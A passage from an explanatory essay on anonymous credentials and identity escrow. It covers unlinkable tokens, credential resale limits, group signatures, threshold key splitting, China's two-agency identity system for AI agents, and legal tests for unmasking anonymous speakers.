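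Timing can shrink a group in the same way. If the soldier collects a token at 2:13 in the morning and spends it at 2:14, the issuer and the website can compare times. Schlesinger and Katz warn that internet addresses, times and unusual amounts can still link payments in their system. An issuer could also put a different label on each customer's token, which the customer would show at every payment. Schlesinger and Katz require systems that promise full unlinkability to use one label for everyone, and users' software would have to check that the issuer does.

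OONI, whose volunteers measure internet censorship, needed credentials that would let it reject fake reports without learning who had sent the real ones. A credential that hides a volunteer's identity achieves little if other details in the report reveal it. OONI found that no existing system met all its needs, so it worked with cryptographers to design its own.

### People without an accepted issuer

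An issuer still has to vouch for each holder, so cryptography doesn't help people whom no issuer accepts. An adult without identity papers can't use them to prove her age, however little the proof would reveal. A refugee may have a genuine document from a government whose signature the website doesn't recognise.

Checks on phones exclude people too. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, spare users from CAPTCHAs by having the manufacturer vouch that a device is genuine and running approved software. Mozilla objects that this would let a few manufacturers decide who can use the web. The Pixel 10 also gets its certificates only if it is running an approved version of Android. People in Myanmar who modify their phones to reach blocked apps would fail a check like this, and they already fail the checks in some capture apps.

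Under Mozilla's plan, a person could go to another issuer if one rejected them, and someone with no issuer could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account. This works for limiting how many pages people read, but not for proving age, because an email provider usually can't confirm a birth date.

Issuers also keep records, so a government that can't see where people use their credentials may still know who asked for one. This is dangerous if few people other than activists want the credential. Building it into driving licences avoids this, because millions of people then hold it for ordinary reasons.

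### Selling a credential

Unlinkable proofs are easy to sell because nobody can tell that they come from the same person. An adult with a digital licence could set up a phone to answer age checks for 10,000 teenagers, and each website would receive 10,000 valid proofs that it couldn't link to one another. Tying the licence to the phone's chip doesn't prevent this, because the answers do come from that phone. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a credential has no limit on its use. Anonymous credits are even easier to transfer, because Schlesinger and Katz designed them so that a holder can convert a token into a new one that someone else can safely use.

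Limiting the number of proofs each credential can give makes selling proofs less profitable. The holder's software could combine a secret in the credential with the website's name, the date and a counter that runs from 1 to 3, then send the resulting code with a proof that it made the code this way. The site rejects any code it has already received, so each credential can give only three proofs a day there, and the site can't tell which proofs came from the same person. A seller would need credentials from 3,334 adults to give 10,000 teenagers one proof each per day. A family that shares one adult's computer might also run into the limit.

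Limits on using a credential must suit its purpose. A teenager who needs only one borrowed proof to open a permanent account could still buy it, and a seller making three sales a day could supply more than 1,000 accounts a year. A personhood credential that allows one account per service would restrict the seller to one account there, but holders could not keep a separate account for sensitive subjects.

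### Stopping someone nobody can name

If a phone is lost or stolen, the issuer needs to cancel the credentials on it. The issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials for verifiers to download, a method that C2PA forbids but SpruceID supports. With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder can show that her credential is not on the list without revealing which credential is hers.

A website may also want to shut out someone who misbehaves. With ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, it can only refuse the current request, because it can't recognise the user's remaining tokens. Cloudflare suggests that users exchange their token for a new one at each visit, so that the site can end someone's access by refusing the exchange. The site might instead reduce a suspected abuser's balance, which would give innocent users some protection against a single mistaken judgement. In Cloudflare's simplest version,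 one site's refusal ends access to every site that accepts the credential, and the user has to wait for one request to finish before making the next.

This works only if the site notices the abuse in time. Suppose a boy uses an anonymous credit token to generate a fake nude picture of a classmate, and she discovers it three weeks later. His token has since changed several times, and the site can't tell which current token descends from the one he used. A permanent pseudonym on that site would let it close his account, which is a good reason for services that can cause delayed harm to prefer pseudonyms. But it would also let the site link everything he had done there, which is a good reason for services that answer medical or legal questions to avoid them.

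Neither design tells the girl who did it. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on admitting agents to websites without identifying them, says that individual rate limits are possible but that lists of banned agents and audits of their behaviour are not. A deposit can't give the police a suspect after a serious crime, and a court can't order the issuer to reveal a link it never had. Some designers would therefore let a chosen authority recover the name in such cases, an approach the next section examines.

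## Identity held in escrow

A girl shown in a fake picture needs to know who made it, while most other users of the same image generator have good reason to keep their names private. Identity escrow tries to meet both needs by hiding names from everyone except a chosen authority. The important questions are who can open the escrow, what they must show first, and who else might gain access.

### Group signatures

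In 1991 Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced the group signature, which anyone can check against the group's single public key. The check shows that a member signed, but not which one. An anonymous credential hides its holder in a similar way, but a group signature also has an opening authority that can identify the signer.

1. When someone joins, her software creates a secret key. The issuer certifies it without seeing it, and enters her name and a membership number in a register.
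2. Each time she signs, her software encrypts her membership number so that only the opening authority can read it. The encryption includes fresh random data, so two of her signatures look unrelated.
3. The software adds a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted number is her own and that she is a valid member. Without this proof, a cheat could encrypt somebody else's number.
4. After a complaint, the opening authority decrypts the number, and the register gives the name. The authority can also prove that it decrypted correctly, so it can't blame another member.

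If the image generator required a group signature for each request, the company would never learn who made the fake picture. The girl could take the picture to the police, who could ask the opening authority for the boy's name.

The authority can open an innocent person's signature just as easily. If the soldier had signed the Papuan video this way, one bribed employee with the opening key could name him, and he might never find out how he was identified.

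### Splitting the key among five parties

Threshold escrow divides the opening key among *n* parties so that any *k* of them can use it together. Suppose the key is 7 and any 3 of 5 parties should be able to use it. A program picks a quadratic curve with height 7 at *x* = 0, such as 7 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives each party one point on it. The heights at *x* = 1 to 5 are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a quadratic curve, so any three parties can work back to 7. Two points fit curves with every possible starting height, so two parties learn nothing about the key. Real systems do this with remainders after division by a huge prime number. They also let each party do its share of the decryption separately, so nobody ever has the whole key.

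The five parties might be a court, a privacy regulator, a bar association, a press freedom group and a university. Suppose each independently has a 10% chance of approving an improper request and a 10% chance of being unable to answer a proper one.

| State of the five parties | Improper request succeeds | Proper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All work as expected | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| One is corrupt and approves everything | 5.2% | 99.6% |
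| One is absent | 0.4% | 94.8% |

Someone who controls the corrupt party needs only two of the other four to open an identity. If one party is absent, abuse is harder, but a proper request then needs three of the remaining four. If two are absent, all three others must agree, and if three are absent, nobody can open anything. A single opening authority with the same error rates would approve 10% of improper requests and miss 10% of proper ones.

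The 0.9% figure holds only if the five parties decide independently. If one government appoints them all and they follow the same instruction, the figure rises back towards 10%. Parties in different countries would be harder to pressure together, but then no single court could order three of them to help the girl.

Threshold escrow can also expire. The parties could switch to a new key every 90 days and delete their shares of the old one. Once three of the five had deleted theirs, nobody could open old signatures, though people could still check them. The soldier would have to trust that those three parties kept no copies.

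### China's two agencies

China has built a national escrow system for AI agents that divides knowledge between government agencies instead of dividing a key. Yifan He and colleagues, who described the system in July 2026, say that outsiders can't inspect or reproduce it, so readers have to rely on their description. Yifan He runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The others work for state bodies that run or supply parts of the system.

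The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows which person a reference number belongs to, and the State Information Center, a public institution under the state planning agency, knows which agents belong to that number.

1. She opens the Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity app. The ministry checks her identity, including a live scan of her face.
2. The ministry tells the Center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number, but no name. The Center will always receive the same number for her, while any other service would receive a different one.
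3. The Center issues her a personal identifier. She goes through these first three steps only once.
4. She installs the Center's connector program on her own computer. Her agent creates a key pair, and she registers the public key with the Center. The Center then signs a credential linking that key to her identifier. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.
5. The China Internet Network Information Center, which manages the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.
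6. When the agent contacts a service that demands accountability, it makes a fresh proof from the credential. The service learns that a verified person stands behind the agent, and keeps the proof.

| Party | What it knows |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Her name and the reference number |
| State Information Center | The reference number, her identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses |
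| China Internet Network Information Center | Her agents' addresses, public keys and current locations on the network |
| A packaging supplier | The address of the agent that called, the time and the proof |

Suppose the supplier ships the boxes and never gets paid. It can't find out who owns the agent, so it has to persuade a court or the police to start a trace. They first compel the Center to give up the reference number for that agent. Then they compel the ministry to say whose number it is. Only the authority running the trace ends up knowing both the agent and its owner's name.

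This protects her well against companies and thieves. The supplier has no passport photograph to lose, unlike Discord's contractors. The Center's records contain agents and the ministry's contain names, so a thief would have to copy both to link a name to an agent.

### One state on both sides

He and colleagues describe the split as institutional, not cryptographic. No technical safeguard makes either agency refuse an improper order, and a state that can compel both can identify anyone. If the law allowed it, the state could combine every user's records at once. They concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better, though they expect the state would appoint its members too. They say they kept the split because the ministry's existing service worked this way and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding national infrastructure.

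The two agencies may also be less separate than the design suggests. Chinese police belong to the ministry that holds the names, so when the police run a trace, the Center is the only outside body involved. *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024), a project presentation, describes an earlier real-name system that Red Date developed with a subsidiary wholly owned by the ministry. That doesn't show that the two agencies share data, but it makes their separation harder to accept without evidence.

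Order No. 173, in force since July 2025, is the legal basis for the ministry's half. It defines a person's "network number" as a string of letters and digits containing no plain identity information. However, the service can also return plain names to government agencies that the law authorises. The Center's developers chose the anonymous mode, and the separation would end if they changed it.

Abuse would be hard to detect. The person identified receives no notice, and although each agency can log its own step, no oversight body can currently combine the logs to see which agent led to which person. Combining them would create the single record the design is meant to avoid.

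Because the tea seller's reference number never changes, the Center can see that all her agents belong to one person and can cut them off together without knowing her name. If she ran a second agent that collected reports of a local protest, an order against her could also stop the agent that buys her packaging. The Center may act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, but He and colleagues say it is not yet settled which agencies qualify or how she could appeal.

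As of July 2026, no law required anyone to bind an agent to a person. But services may demand the credential, and as more of them do, unbound agents will be able to use fewer services. South Korea's portals kept checking identities after the law stopped requiring it.

He et al. acknowledge that a critic could describe their system as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that binding is voluntary, that businesses never see a name, and that neither agency can identify anyone alone. They conclude that such a system is justified only in a country that can keep its tracing authority in check, but they decline to say whether China meets that condition.

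The launch was due between July and September 2026, and it's unclear whether the system opened on time. The July paper contains no measurements but promises later figures on how many agents people bind, how much misuse occurs and how often authorities trace someone. Government secrecy rules may limit some of these figures to rough ranges. He and colleagues say that a low number of traces would prove little, because the system might be deterring misuse or few people might be using it. Even an exact number wouldn't show how many traces were improper.

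Other Chinese schemes that are easy to confuse with this one have started. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, runs its own agent identity network. Xinhua reported that Xiamen became the network's second trial city, after Beijing, on 18 September, and Securities Times reported on 9 October that the network was open to applicants. A third scheme uses identity codes from a set of national standards. Its organisers had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July, according to 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

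### Companies or the state?

He and colleagues offer a rule for deciding where escrow belongs. If people have more to fear from companies, escrow suits them because it removes their names from the companies' records. If they have more to fear from the state, they should hold their own credentials and decide what to disclose, as with the EU's identity wallets. Escrow also makes more sense for acts with legal consequences, such as contracts. Under the rule, escrow shouldn't be used at all if the courts can't restrain the tracing authority, whatever companies might do.

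The tea seller fits the rule best. Her tax office already knows her name, and she mainly worries that a large sales platform will identify her suppliers and undercut her. Escrow withholds her name but still leaves cheated customers someone to pursue. It doesn't hide her business habits, because her agent has the same address on every platform. If her dispute is with a local official, she belongs in the other category.

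A journalist who fled Iran and now works in Germany fears the Iranian government but not the German one. An escrow system run by German agencies might suit her if German courts refused Iranian requests to trace her. He et al. think a country with strong courts must refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the request meets the first country's own standards. They predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries. But Iran might try to identify her without sending a request. Saudi Arabia got its critics' contact details through an employee at Twitter. Under 3-of-5 escrow, it would have had to recruit three such people in separate organisations. The journalist's sources in Iran are worse off, since the government they fear would control any escrow system there.

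A woman hiding from a violent former husband fears one man, not companies in general or the state. He may buy her address from a company or get it from a friend in the police. The rule would treat him as a private threat and recommend escrow, which keeps her name out of the records he could buy. Escrow won't protect her if he is a police officer, or if he falsely reports that her agent threatened him and the authorities open a trace. If he uses an anonymous agent to harass her, she can't unmask him herself and must persuade the police to do it. He et al. acknowledge this cost to victims, but argue that any private route to a name would also be open to abusers.

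The rule sorts people by what they fear most, but a national system covers everyone. Even if most of its users resemble the tea seller, the system could still endanger the rest. An opt-out helps them only if services continue to accept agents without the credential.

### What a court should ask first

Under escrow, whoever approves the trace, rather than a website, decides whether to name someone, so the standard for approval matters as much as the cryptography. American courts have worked on this problem in cases about anonymous speech. The Disruptive Competition Project cites several, including *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, in which the Supreme Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

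The best-known test comes from a 2001 ruling by a New Jersey appeal court. Dendrite International, a software company, wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The court said that a company in this position must do four things.

1. It must try to notify the anonymous speaker, for example by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a reply.
2. It must identify the exact statements it objects to.
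3. It must produce enough evidence to support each part of its legal claim.
4. If it does all this, the judge must still weigh the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite couldn't show that the posts had harmed it, so the speaker stayed anonymous. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's supreme court kept the notice and evidence requirements but dropped the separate weighing at the end, reasoning that the evidence test already covered it. English courts are more willing to order disclosure. To get a Norwich Pharmacal order, a claimant must show an arguable wrong and a real need for the name, and the judge then decides whether disclosure is proportionate.

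| Procedure | Does the speaker hear about it first? | What must the person asking show? |
|---|---|---|
| *Dendrite* | Yes, if notice reaches them | Evidence for each part of the claim, then a balancing of interests |
| *Cahill* | Yes, if notice reaches them | Evidence strong enough to avoid dismissal before trial |
| Norwich Pharmacal order | Not necessarily | An arguable wrong, need and proportionality |
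| South Korean request for user details, before 2022 | No | Nothing to a judge |
| Trace in China's agent system | No | A valid legal order, with no evidence standard described |

If Major General Pangemanan had sued over the Papuan video in New Jersey, he might have claimed that it was a fabrication that damaged his name. Under *Dendrite* he would have needed evidence of that before the court would identify who filmed the beating. He apologised within days of his denial, so his case would have failed at that stage.

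The *Dendrite* test governs civil lawsuits. Criminal investigators in the United States generally use warrants and subpoenas, which follow other rules and often give the speaker no chance to object. The test therefore protects speakers less from the police than from companies.

An escrow system could still adopt its first step. He and colleagues say that any notice would have to come from the authority running the trace, since the two agencies see only a reference number. But the Center knows which agent the request concerns, and could write to that agent's working address to say that someone had asked for the owner's name. The owner could then reply through a lawyer without giving their name. Investigators would sometimes need to delay the message to stop a suspect from fleeing or destroying evidence, and a judge could limit the delay.

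### A door built for one authority

Security researchers have objected to escrow since the 1990s, when the debate was about encryption keys. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while the government kept a copy of every chip's key. Each key was split between NIST and a division of the Treasury, two agencies of the same state, like the two in China. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the escrow and still use the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and the plan failed.

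In 1997 and again in 2015, Harold Abelson and other cryptographers argued against escrow schemes in general. They said that a stored means of access attracts thieves, that it adds complexity and so creates new flaws, and that once one government has it, others will demand the same. He and colleagues, whose design splits the records, think splitting answers the first argument and partly answers the second, but they admit that their design does not answer the third.

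A thief would now have to rob two agencies, but intruders have also exploited access meant for police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown people switched on the police wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's equipment and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2021, hackers sent Apple and Meta forged emergency police requests, and both companies handed over customers' details. A forged order that convinces the Center might convince the ministry as well. Five independent parties would be harder to fool if each checked the order with the court that supposedly issued it.

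Escrowed names are in one way more dangerous than escrowed encryption keys. People can replace an exposed key and protect their future calls, but they can't become anonymous again once the wrong person has their name. The third argument also becomes more serious with time. A law that limits tracing to violent crime can later be extended to cover insulting an official, and the change would apply to everything people had already signed. If the soldier's signature is still on copies of the video by then, whoever controls the escrow can open it, unless too little of the old key remains.
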